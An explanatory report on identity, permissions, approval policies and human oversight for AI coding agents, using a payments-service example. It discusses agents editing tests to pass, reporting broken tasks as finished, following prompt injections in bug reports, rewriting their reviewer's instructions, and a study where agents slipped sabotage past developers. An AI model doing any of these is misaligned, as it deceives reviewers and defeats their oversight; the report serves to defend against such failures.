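The bottom row shows why the chain matters. The search agent may read the refunds code when the engineer starts it herself, but not when the writing agent starts it, because the writing agent doesn't have that permission to pass on. If the search agent acted only under its own identity, the writing agent could get the refunds code by asking the search agent for it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more access does something for a program that isn't allowed to do it itself.

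OAuth's token exchange procedure lets one agent pass permissions to another. The writing agent sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for one that the search agent can use. The new token can name the engineer as the person the work is for, the search agent as the current actor, and the writing agent as the previous one. But the standard doesn't require the server to reduce the permissions, so the company has to set that rule. If the rule is careless, the server would pass on all of the writing agent's permissions.

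Work that crosses company boundaries needs another step. Suppose the test agent has to send trial payments to an outside card processor, whose server has no record of it. DeCock describes a new specification called identity chaining, in which the agent first exchanges its token with its own company's server for a short-lived grant addressed to the processor. The agent then presents the grant to the processor's server, which checks it and issues its own token. The processor learns who authorised the request and what that person could permit, and that the agent's company vouches for both.

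The payments company may not want to share everything in its internal token, such as the names of its systems. A related proposal has the company's server remove those details before issuing the grant.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a working version of this design on a code-hosting platform. When a team turns on a "flow", GitLab's term for an automated agent task, GitLab creates a service account for it and adds that account to the project with the Developer role. When an engineer starts the flow, GitLab creates a one-time identity for the run. The service account owns the run's token, which also contains the engineer's user ID.

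Each run gets the more restrictive of the engineer's role and the agent's role. The agent's role is Developer, so it gets only Developer rights even when the engineer has the more powerful Maintainer role. A junior colleague with fewer rights than the agent can't use it to get around his own limits.

The same rule applies to projects. Suppose the engineer can open the payments, refunds and salaries projects, and the team has added the service account to payments, refunds and the website. The run can reach payments and refunds. It can reach refunds even if she started it to fix a payments bug and has never used the flow there, because the overlap doesn't depend on the task. For administrators, who can open everything, the only limit on projects is the service account's membership. A team that adds the account to every project for convenience gives up much of the protection.

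The two exceptions are the chat assistant and scheduled runs, which don't use a composite identity. Scheduled runs have no engineer to name, so the service account's role is the only limit on what they can do. The account for a nightly security scan, for example, should have fewer permissions than that of an agent under an engineer's direction.

On a finished change, the service account appears on the commits, but GitLab names the engineer as the author of the merge request. GitLab does this because security and accounting rules such as SOC 2 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act typically forbid people to approve their own code for release, and GitLab treats asking an AI system to write code as equivalent to writing it. If the service account counted as the author, an engineer could approve code she had asked an AI system to write.

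To trace a bad commit, an investigator can use the service account's name to look up the session, which shows who started the run. The job logs show which commands the agent ran. GitLab warns against inferring too much from any one record. An agent's membership of a project shows only that it could have opened the project. The audit events for API requests (requests from one program to another) cover only one of GitLab's two interfaces and leave out Git operations such as copying a repository. GitLab also deletes sessions after a set period, so a company that finds a fault a year later may be unable to trace it.

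### Two other approaches

The identity company Descope runs its internal coding agent, Shuni, under a borrowed account, but has removed some of the usual dangers. *How We Built Accountable Identity For Shuni, Our AI Coding Agent* explains that engineers start Shuni by mentioning it on a GitHub issue. The system checks that the person is an authorised user, then fetches a short-lived GitHub token for that engineer from a separate credential store. Shuni writes the change and opens a pull request with the engineer as the commit's author. Shuni has no shared account to fall back on, so if the store has no valid authorisation for the engineer, it stops and posts a sign-in link.

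Descope rejected a shared bot account because nobody could tell who had asked for a change. It also rejected keeping engineers' long-lived tokens inside the agent, because a leaked token would let someone do anything the engineer could do on GitHub. With the design it chose, Descope only had to revoke one connection when an engineer left, and Shuni could no longer push to anything that engineer could reach.

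The drawback is that GitHub's record of a commit shows a person even when an agent did the work. To find out whether it was a person or an agent, an investigator has to compare that record with the credential store's log and Shuni's log. Descope describes these as three independent systems that agree, but it runs two of them itself. Shuni's limits also depend on the engineer's. Descope points out that the agent can't merge to the main branch if the engineer can't, but an agent working for a senior engineer who can merge may be able to do so too, unless the token's scope rules it out. Descope plans to add limits for each repository.

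Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own entry in the company directory, alongside those of employees, and makes a person called a sponsor responsible for it. The agent can act with its own permissions or on behalf of a user who has signed in. This suits a company with many agents outside software development, because the company can list them all in the same directory and switch one off everywhere. But a sponsor answers for the agent's existence and purpose and may know nothing about a particular run, so the company still needs to know who gave the agent the task to trace a bad commit.

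Descope advises against giving agents privileged service accounts, because companies lose track of them. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. Despite this difference, both would link every action to a responsible person. For code, GitLab's version seems the better compromise, because the commit shows that an agent wrote it and the agent can't use the engineer's higher permissions. Neither Descope, which sells the credential store, nor GitLab reports a comparison of the designs.

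### Signed commits and audit logs

The author's name on a commit is, by itself, weak evidence of who made it. Git lets anyone enter any name and email address, so an agent or an attacker can create a commit that appears to come from a colleague.

A signature makes this much harder. The agent's machine computes a fingerprint of the commit, including its contents and its place in the history, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The code platform checks the signature against the public key registered to the account. If someone changes even one character of the commit, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that whoever controlled the key made exactly this commit.

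An agent on an engineer's laptop may be able to sign commits with her key, which would make its work appear to be hers, so the agent needs its own key. Rebasing also loses signatures, because it replaces the signed commits with new ones. When the check-in agent rebases the payments fix, the final version can carry the check-in agent's signature or the platform's, but not the writing agent's. The company therefore needs a log that links the new commit to the old one.

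A useful log entry for the payments fix would include the engineer, the agent and its run number, the model version, the instructions, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the resulting commit. The company should keep the log where the agent can't edit it. It can also make tampering detectable by storing a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one. If someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. Someone who could rewrite every later entry could still hide the change, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system.

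Detailed logs also record a lot about people. Flanagan worries that identifying agents across services could reveal what their users are trying to do and under what constraints. She mainly has private life in mind, such as a job search, but a manager could also use a log kept for tracing bad commits to count how often each engineer asked for help. A company can reduce the risk by restricting access to the instructions and deleting them once they are no longer likely to be useful in an investigation.

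### What the five payments agents may do

The table gives one sensible set of limits for the payments agents. None of the agents may read live customer data or the running service's passwords.

| Agent | May read | May write | May run | May merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The issue and the payments code | Its own branch, except tests and CI settings; a pull request | The build and tests, in an isolated workspace | No |
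| Review | The issue, the change and the payments code | Comments on the pull request | Code search | No |
| Security | The change, the payments code and the libraries it uses | Private findings | Trial attacks on an isolated copy, without internet access | No |
| Test | The issue, the change and existing tests | Test files on a separate branch | Tests on the old and new code | No |
| Check-in | The change, CI results and approvals | A rebased copy of the branch | CI and the merge queue | Yes, once all required checks and approvals are in place |

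Each row is an upper limit. Under a composite identity, an engineer who isn't allowed to merge payments code can't get it merged by starting the check-in agent herself.

The security agent reports its findings privately because a public comment about an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The writing agent can't edit tests, so it can't cheat by changing them to pass. Legitimate changes to tests go through the test agent's branch.

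The check-in agent is the most dangerous of the five because it can both write and merge code. While resolving a conflict, it might change how long the service remembers a key, then merge its own edit. To prevent this, the company can limit the agent to requesting merges. The platform's merge queue would then run fresh tests before merging. If a conflict needs new code, the check-in agent can return it to the writing agent.

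Broad roles can't always give agents different permissions. A role that lets one agent push to a branch usually lets another do the same, and GitLab gives the service account for every flow the Developer role. To stop a review agent from writing code, a company would need narrower token permissions or rules on particular branches and files. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can describe an exact action, such as "push to branch fix-412 in payments", but it only helps if the code platform supports it.

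### The state of the standards

NIST opened its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments by 2 April. Their questions included how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can predict all its actions, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. They proposed starting with agents inside organisations and listed software development as one of three possible uses to study.

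The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE has since published a summary of them on a new resource hub (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the centre's newer term for AI.

In its August post, which draws on the comments, NIST warns against five habits: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on people to approve requests. Many of the underlying problems are decades old, and NIST's main argument is that companies can avoid most of the trouble with standards they already have. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,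 2026), followed on 27 October. NIST has not yet produced a practical guide to agent identity, which is to be the final product of a planned demonstration project.

The IETF has moved faster in some areas. Its steering group has approved identity chaining, which is on its way to becoming a proposed standard. Its workload identity group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and is continuing it as AIMS. That draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards. In the OAuth group, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes a way for a program to use a company's existing single sign-on system to get a token for an outside service.

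DeCock also describes an early draft that would let a service require a person's consent for a specific action. If the check-in agent tried to release the payments fix, the release system could refuse and return a signed description of the exact operation. Once an authorised person approved it, the authorisation server would issue a token for that operation alone. In many current products, the agent itself asks the engineer for confirmation, and the system that carries out the action can't check what she agreed to. Under the draft, the agent couldn't get her approval for one release and then use it to perform another.

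Many other proposals overlap. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group alone. One of them, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is an attempt to combine several OAuth extensions into a single system. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two separate proposals for agent authorisation, both called AAuth. Most of these drafts will probably never become standards.

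A white paper edited by South (2025) listed delegated authority and access control at large scale among the long-term questions about highly autonomous agents. A year later, OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE provide most of what a software team needs inside one company. A team can reasonably build on those now and wait before adopting anything designed only for agents. Delegation across several companies is less settled.

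### What an identity can't show

Identity records show who acted and with what permission, but not whether the action was right. An agent can have a unique name, a fresh token and a valid signature and still write code that charges customers twice. Once someone noticed the bug, the records would help the company find the agent's other commits and the engineer who requested them.

The records can also point to the wrong source. If the writing agent follows a prompt injection in a bug report, the log will correctly show the agent acting for the engineer, although neither she nor the company wanted the change. An investigator could discover this only if the log also included what the agent had read. Booth and colleagues list tracking prompts and data sources as a separate area of work for this sort of reason.

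An agent can also drift from its task without breaking a rule. A reader commenting on NIST's August post pointed out that an agent may switch tools, bring in another agent or find a different route to its goal, with valid authorisation at every step. The engineer who asked for a fix to the double charge may then get a redesigned payment system, built within the permissions she gave. Tighter permissions would limit this drift, but the writing agent needs permission to edit the payments code, and that permission allows bad edits as well as good ones.

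## Who may approve an agent's change?

In a payments service, a person other than the engineer who asked for a change should approve anything that affects money, access or customer data. An agent can reasonably approve a change if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. GitHub and Anthropic both sell products that let an agent approve changes, so companies now have to decide which changes an agent may approve.

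### One person behind two agents

Separation of duties means that no party may both make a change and authorise it. In a finance department, one employee might enter a supplier's bill and another release the payment. A dishonest employee would then need an accomplice, and the second employee can catch the first one's mistakes. Software teams usually apply the principle by requiring someone other than the author to approve a change.

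The rule that someone other than the author must approve a change becomes ambiguous when agents write and review code. If an engineer starts both the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it, the platform records an author and a separate approver, even though she instructed both. She could divert customers' refunds to her own account by telling the writing agent to add the code and the review agent to ignore it.

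The review agent may still catch her honest mistakes. How well it guards against dishonesty depends on who controls it:

| Who controls the approval | What she needs to get a harmful change merged |
|---|---|
| She does, through the review agent's instructions | Nothing more |
| Another team, which sets the review agent's instructions and model | A change that fools the review agent |
| Another person, who reads the change | An accomplice, or a colleague who doesn't notice |

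Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents, does not let engineers control the review agent that approves their work. The company's head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the agent's instructions or criteria, and swapping the model counts as a change of policy (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). The agent's approval is still a weaker check than a second person's, because an engineer who can run the agent repeatedly can keep rewording a harmful change until it passes.

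### How GitHub's rules changed

GitHub's rule, like GitLab's composite identity, depends on who asked for the change. In July 2025, GitHub told engineers that if a repository required approvals, they couldn't approve a pull request they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot. The wording was slightly softer by September 2026. The engineer's approval "won't count toward the required number", according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so another reviewer still has to approve. If the repository requires no approvals, the engineer can review and merge the change herself.

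GitHub has a separate rule for running automated workflows, which many projects use for CI. Testing an agent's code means running it, and these workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, they wait until a person clicks a button to approve them, so the agent can't find out whether its tests pass until someone is free. In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn off this requirement (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). Approval is still the default in the September documentation, and GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. Skipping approval makes sense for tests that run without secrets, since an engineer with ten background agents would otherwise have to click every time one of them pushed a correction.

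The biggest change is that Copilot's own approval can now count towards a pull request's required approvals. In September 2025, GitHub said that Copilot's reviews were always comments and never counted. A year later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that administrators could let them count. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval.

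Where administrators turn this on, an engineer's own change can merge without anyone else seeing it. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot has given full reviews to pull requests from its own writing agent since August 2026, but the September announcement leaves unclear whether Copilot's approval of them counts. If it does, an engineer could ask Copilot for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge the result. A company that relies on the rule that requesters can't approve changes they asked for should test this case before turning the feature on.

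Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so teams can try out new instructions before merging them (GitHub). A pull request can therefore change the instructions its own reviewer follows, which matters much more once that reviewer's approval counts toward merging.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reports that Anthropic has launched a suite of agents in beta that review, fix and approve changes. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that a policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve changes. The product reads this file from the main version of the code, so a pull request can't loosen its own rules.

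But a careless policy can leave large gaps in review. The author can count as one of the required people, so if the policy requires only one person, nobody else may have to look at the change. Claude can also approve an unreviewed change unless the policy makes its approval depend on a code review. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

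### Should a person approve every change?

Microsoft's security-compliance group, whose agents update flawed libraries, has people approve every change. GitHub said in April 2026 that a person must review and merge whatever the Copilot agent that writes code produces. A human reviewer may know things that aren't in the files, and the company can hold that person responsible. Agents' code can also look better than it is. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites research that found more repetition and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) in agents' code than in human code.

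Outages tend to push companies to require more human approval. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool for tracking cloud costs failed in one region. The *Financial Times* linked the failure to an AI agent, while Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured access. Amazon still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. *The Stack* pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

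Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. But according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, internal documents described a 90-day "code safety reset" that added "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems, including ordering and payments. Both accounts could be true if the reset covered all changes to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

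Amazon says that none of the March incidents involved AI-written code. In one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, closer review of agents' code wouldn't have prevented any of the incidents.

The main objection to requiring a person to approve every change is that people can approve changes without reading them. Before the web-hosting company Vercel relaxed its rules, reviewers approved more than half of the pull requests in its largest repository without commenting, and approved 18% in under five minutes (Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). Some of those changes presumably needed no comment. Google Cloud describes developers who clicked "Approve" reflexively when agents sent them a constant stream of small requests.

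### Letting the risk decide

Vercel now uses a language model to rate each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, login, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high risk and always need human review. An agent can approve the rest, such as changes to styling and documentation. Two fixed rules override the model's ratings. Any change to 100 or more files is high risk, and changes to certain protected files always need human review.

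In the trial, 671 low-risk changes merged without human review, and Vercel later reverted (undid) none of them. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. With so few reverts, the difference could easily be chance, and engineers probably asked for reviews of the changes they were less sure about. Vercel calculated that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, one or two unreviewed changes would be reverted each week, since the repository gets about 400 pull requests a week and 58% now merge without human review.

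The case for this approach is that it saves reviewers' attention for the changes that need it. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. But they still approved about the same share of high-risk changes with little scrutiny (11.9%, compared with 12.4% before). The one rollback linked to an incident came from a change that the model had correctly rated high risk and a person had approved.

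Other companies report similar gains in speed. At Assembled, a customer-support software company, coding agents had increased the median wait for a first review from 3.5 hours to more than 16. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, says that after an agent began approving low-risk changes, merges reached 2.4 times their level before the company used agents. The messaging company Customer.io reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that agent-approved changes took a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours before. Its high-risk changes slowed to about a day.

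Ona's median time from opening a change to merging it fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1, and merges roughly tripled in a month. Engineers also began to submit smaller changes, so the amount of work may not have tripled. Stark gives no figures for reverts or defects.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to recognise the risk in advance. Vercel's model rates 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in 12 would skip human review unless it touched a protected file. Written criteria can miss dangerous changes too. Ona lets its agent approve a change of fewer than 1,000 lines that leaves six things alone:

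- Protobuf files, which define the format of messages between programs
- Database migrations
- Infrastructure and CI settings
- Login and permissions
- Audit logs
- Monitoring

Suppose an agent shortens the time the payments service stores a key from 24 hours to 24 minutes. A customer who retries a payment after half an hour would then pay twice. The one-line edit meets all of Ona's criteria, so a payments company needs criteria that mention payments.

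### Agents approve and people check the results

No company described here leaves all approvals to agents, though the reasoning at Intercom, which makes customer-service software, comes closer to that than most. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents approve more than 19% of its changes with no human reviewer, and mentions a goal of more than 50%. The review agent refuses large changes, so Intercom also sorts changes by risk. The engineer who ships a change has to watch it go live, be ready to undo it and answer for the result.

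Intercom argues that people can't properly review the volume of code agents now write, and that some faults appear only in live use. Most of its largest outages didn't come from changes to product code, so code review couldn't have prevented them. Downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled, although Intercom changed many other things in that period.

Its other figures are less informative about approval. It reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones, but these rates compare changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them. Agents may also have had the easier tasks.

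Checking a sample of merged changes works well for common problems but badly for rare, serious ones. Suppose agents approve 500 changes a month, one of which contains a serious fault, and people read a random 10%. On average it would take ten months for the sample to include a faulty change, and the reader would still have to spot the fault. Monitoring the live service would probably reveal the fault sooner, but only after it had affected customers. Undoing the change would then fix a problem with a web page's colours, but it wouldn't make leaked card details private again.

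### What audit and payment standards require

Audit standards leave much of the decision about who may approve a change to the company. SOC 2, a framework that business customers often expect software suppliers to meet, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes, but lets it design the procedure. ISO 27001, an international security standard, calls for companies to separate conflicting duties and follow a set procedure for changes.

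Companies interpret these requirements differently. Vercel says they don't specifically require manual peer review. Intercom says it worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that its automated reviews and records meet both standards. At Ona, an agent may approve a change, but a person always merges it, and the company treats the merge as the approval for SOC 2. That person may be the change's author, but GitLab says such rules typically forbid people to approve their own code.

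Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires a company to review its own software for vulnerabilities before release, either by hand or with automated tools. For a manual review, the reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the author, and management must approve the result. Every change to a live system also needs documented approval by authorised parties and a procedure for recovering if it fails. This version dates from 2024, before background coding agents, and doesn't specify whether an agent can be an authorised party. A payments company should ask its assessor before it lets an agent approve changes to systems that handle card data.

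Auditors also check whether the company follows its own rules. If its written policy requires a colleague to approve every change, the company has to amend the policy before an agent approves any.

### A policy for the payments service

The payments company could adopt the rules below. Every change must also pass CI and the review and security agents' checks. If a change falls under several rules, all of them apply.

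| Change | Who must approve, other than the requester |
|---|---|
| Documentation, code comments, wording on internal pages | Nobody; it merges automatically |
| New tests that leave existing tests alone | Nobody, if each new test catches a planted fault |
| Internal reports and other code that can't affect a payment | One engineer |
| Charges, refunds, how long keys last, library updates, edits to existing tests | One payments engineer |
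| Login, permissions, customer data, fixes for security flaws | A payments engineer and a security engineer |
| Database migrations | A payments engineer and a database specialist |
| CI settings, agents' instructions, this policy | The head of the platform team |

Agents' instructions are often plain text files that look like documentation, so the policy has to list them separately. Otherwise an agent could rewrite its reviewer's instructions in a change that merges automatically.

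The fix for the double charge falls under three of these rules. It changes how the service charges cards, it adds a database table to store the keys, and, after the security agent's finding, it checks which customer owns each key. So a payments engineer, a database specialist and a security engineer must each approve it, though one colleague could fill two of those roles. The change is short, but it needs this much review because a mistake could charge thousands of customers twice.

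File paths and other fixed rules should decide which row applies. A model may move a change to a stricter row but not to a looser one, and the engineer who asked for the change may not move it at all. The company should also limit who can dismiss a reviewer's objection, because coding agents often have write access. The newsletter Main Branch points out that anyone with write access on GitHub could dismiss an objection until a recent update let teams choose who can.

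After approval, the service releases the change to 1% of customers first. It returns to the previous version automatically if any of these things happens:

- The same key produces two successful charges, even once.
- A customer sees another customer's payment details.
- The share of failed payments stays at twice its usual level for five minutes.
- The monitoring itself stops reporting.

The on-call engineer can also order a rollback without anyone's approval, because it restores a version that has already passed these checks. A new emergency fix still needs a second person's approval.

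A trial release has to last long enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one payment in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 payments for a 95% chance of seeing it. A service with 100,000 payments a day would need three days to reach that number with the change released to 1% of customers. Rolling back the code doesn't return anyone's money, so the team needs a list of affected payments to refund. A rollback also requires the old version to work with the new database, so the specialist should check this before approving a migration.

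Before its trial, Vercel decided to stop if reverts exceeded three times their usual rate. The payments company can set a stricter limit because its automatic merges should be nearly harmless. People should read a random tenth of them. If any automatic merge causes a rollback, that kind of change should need a person's approval until the team understands what went wrong.

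## Do people still catch errors when they supervise many agents?

People often miss serious errors by agents, and supervising several agents at once probably makes this worse. In two large experiments, most participants approved a dangerous command or accepted sabotaged code. Older research on automation found that people monitor machines less well when they have other work to do. But no study of coding agents seems to have compared how many errors the same engineer catches when supervising two agents versus ten.

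### Three weaknesses of human monitors

People tend to over-trust a machine that is usually right. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched for engine faults. The volunteers missed many of the faults that the system failed to handle, especially if it had been consistently reliable. Volunteers who only monitored the system caught nearly all of these faults. An engineer who plans one agent's task while another agent works is in a similar position to the volunteers who had several jobs.

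People also become less vigilant when there is rarely anything to find. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the few times it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Reading code is more interesting than watching a dial, so attention may last longer. But as agents improve, faults become rarer, and reviewers have less reason to expect one in the next change.

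Finally, people who leave the work to a machine lose some of the understanding they need to take over. In an experiment Endsley and Kiris published in 1995, people made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer. When the computer failed, those who had fully relied on it took longer to decide for themselves. Some users of the ParallelPilot dashboard described a similar loss.

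### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All the developers used agents for their jobs at least once a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and identified four kinds of oversight.

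| Kind of oversight | What developers do | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions, forbid certain actions, write standing instructions | Developers know little about how the agent works, and it sometimes ignores instructions |
| Planning with the agent | Agree on a design, split up the task, sometimes write the most important code by hand | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs |
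| Monitoring during the run | Watch the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and stop it if necessary | The stated reasoning may be wrong, and a corrected agent often doesn't get back on track |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, run tests, ask for corrections | The code is unfamiliar, and each correction requires another review |

The developers rarely monitored agents during a run. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check at the end. An engineer who lets agents work for hours may not have these advantages.

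To save time in review, the developers relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan is good, the work is probably good too. One developer looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the code, or at the agent's summary of it, will reveal any problem.
- In unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

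These habits are understandable, but the agent being checked also wrote the plan, the summary and often the tests, so an early misunderstanding can affect all of them. If the writing agent in the payments example assumes that a retry always comes within a minute, its plan, code, tests and summary may be consistent and still be wrong. Developers who trust the agent in areas they don't know well also check its work least in those areas.

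Some developers were much stricter with important code. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where mistakes matter less. The interviews describe experienced developers' habits well, but they can't show how many errors those habits let through.

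### The sabotage experiment

Ye, Zou and colleagues tested this more directly in *Coding with "Enemy"* (2026). More than 100 developers worked with coding agents that slipped sabotage into the code. According to Long and colleagues' summary of the results, 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the alerts. The most common reason for missing the sabotage was that developers barely reviewed the code (67%), followed by plausible cover stories (22%) and trust built up through routine use (11%).

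The 94% figure probably overstates how often developers miss ordinary errors. A saboteur tries to make harmful code look harmless, while an honest mistake may crash the program or fail a test. Developers also see ordinary mistakes every day and know what many of them look like, but few would expect an agent to sabotage their work.

The main reason for the failures does apply to ordinary errors, though. A developer who barely reads the code will miss an accidental fault as easily as a deliberate one, unless a test or another tool catches it. Agents' accidental mistakes can also be convincing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 39% said they often received output that was plausible but wrong, and 41% said agents often reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken.

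### Approving without looking

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

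Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

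The testers may have been less careful than at work because the test environment put none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check. The artificial setting doesn't explain the fall from 17% to 5% as well, but people who got through more than 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

If the number of requests causes the fatigue, engineers supervising parallel agents will tire sooner. For example, if each agent asked for permission 12 times an hour, an engineer would reach 50 requests in a little over four hours with one agent and in 50 minutes with five.

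Developers start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission request didn't give enough information to judge what would happen (some involved both problems). A request to run an installation script, for example, may look routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

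*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer also has to decide whether the command suits the task. For example, deleting a folder of old test data might be right for a clean-up job but wrong for a payments fix.

Developers who review code closely don't seem to be much more careful with these requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews.

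Respondents who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a warning in a training course would fix the problem.

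### Code that developers don't fully understand

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload. But 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 58% said the same of keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents. About half had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce.

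Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person concentrating on code reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, a person would need 35 to 100 minutes to read what one agent writes in ten minutes of continuous writing. Agents also spend time searching files and running tests, but three busy agents could still easily produce more than one engineer can read.

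Small jobs can then become slow. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to change a font size and first had to spend "quite a bit of time" working out the agent's code. The same problem would be more serious on the payments service. If customers started to see double charges, the engineer on call would have to learn how the code worked before she could repair it.

A survey for Undo, which sells debugging software, found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code (InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026)). The finding benefits Undo, but it is consistent with the LeadDev survey, in which most respondents didn't understand every detail of AI-generated changes.

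### Are reviewers becoming less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over about seven months. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
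| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The pull requests stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers looked less closely. They argue that if people had merely learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more changes but kept commenting as much as before. This argument is weak because the agents received updates during the study, and better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Without a measure of code quality, it is hard to tell whether reviewers looked less closely or the code improved.

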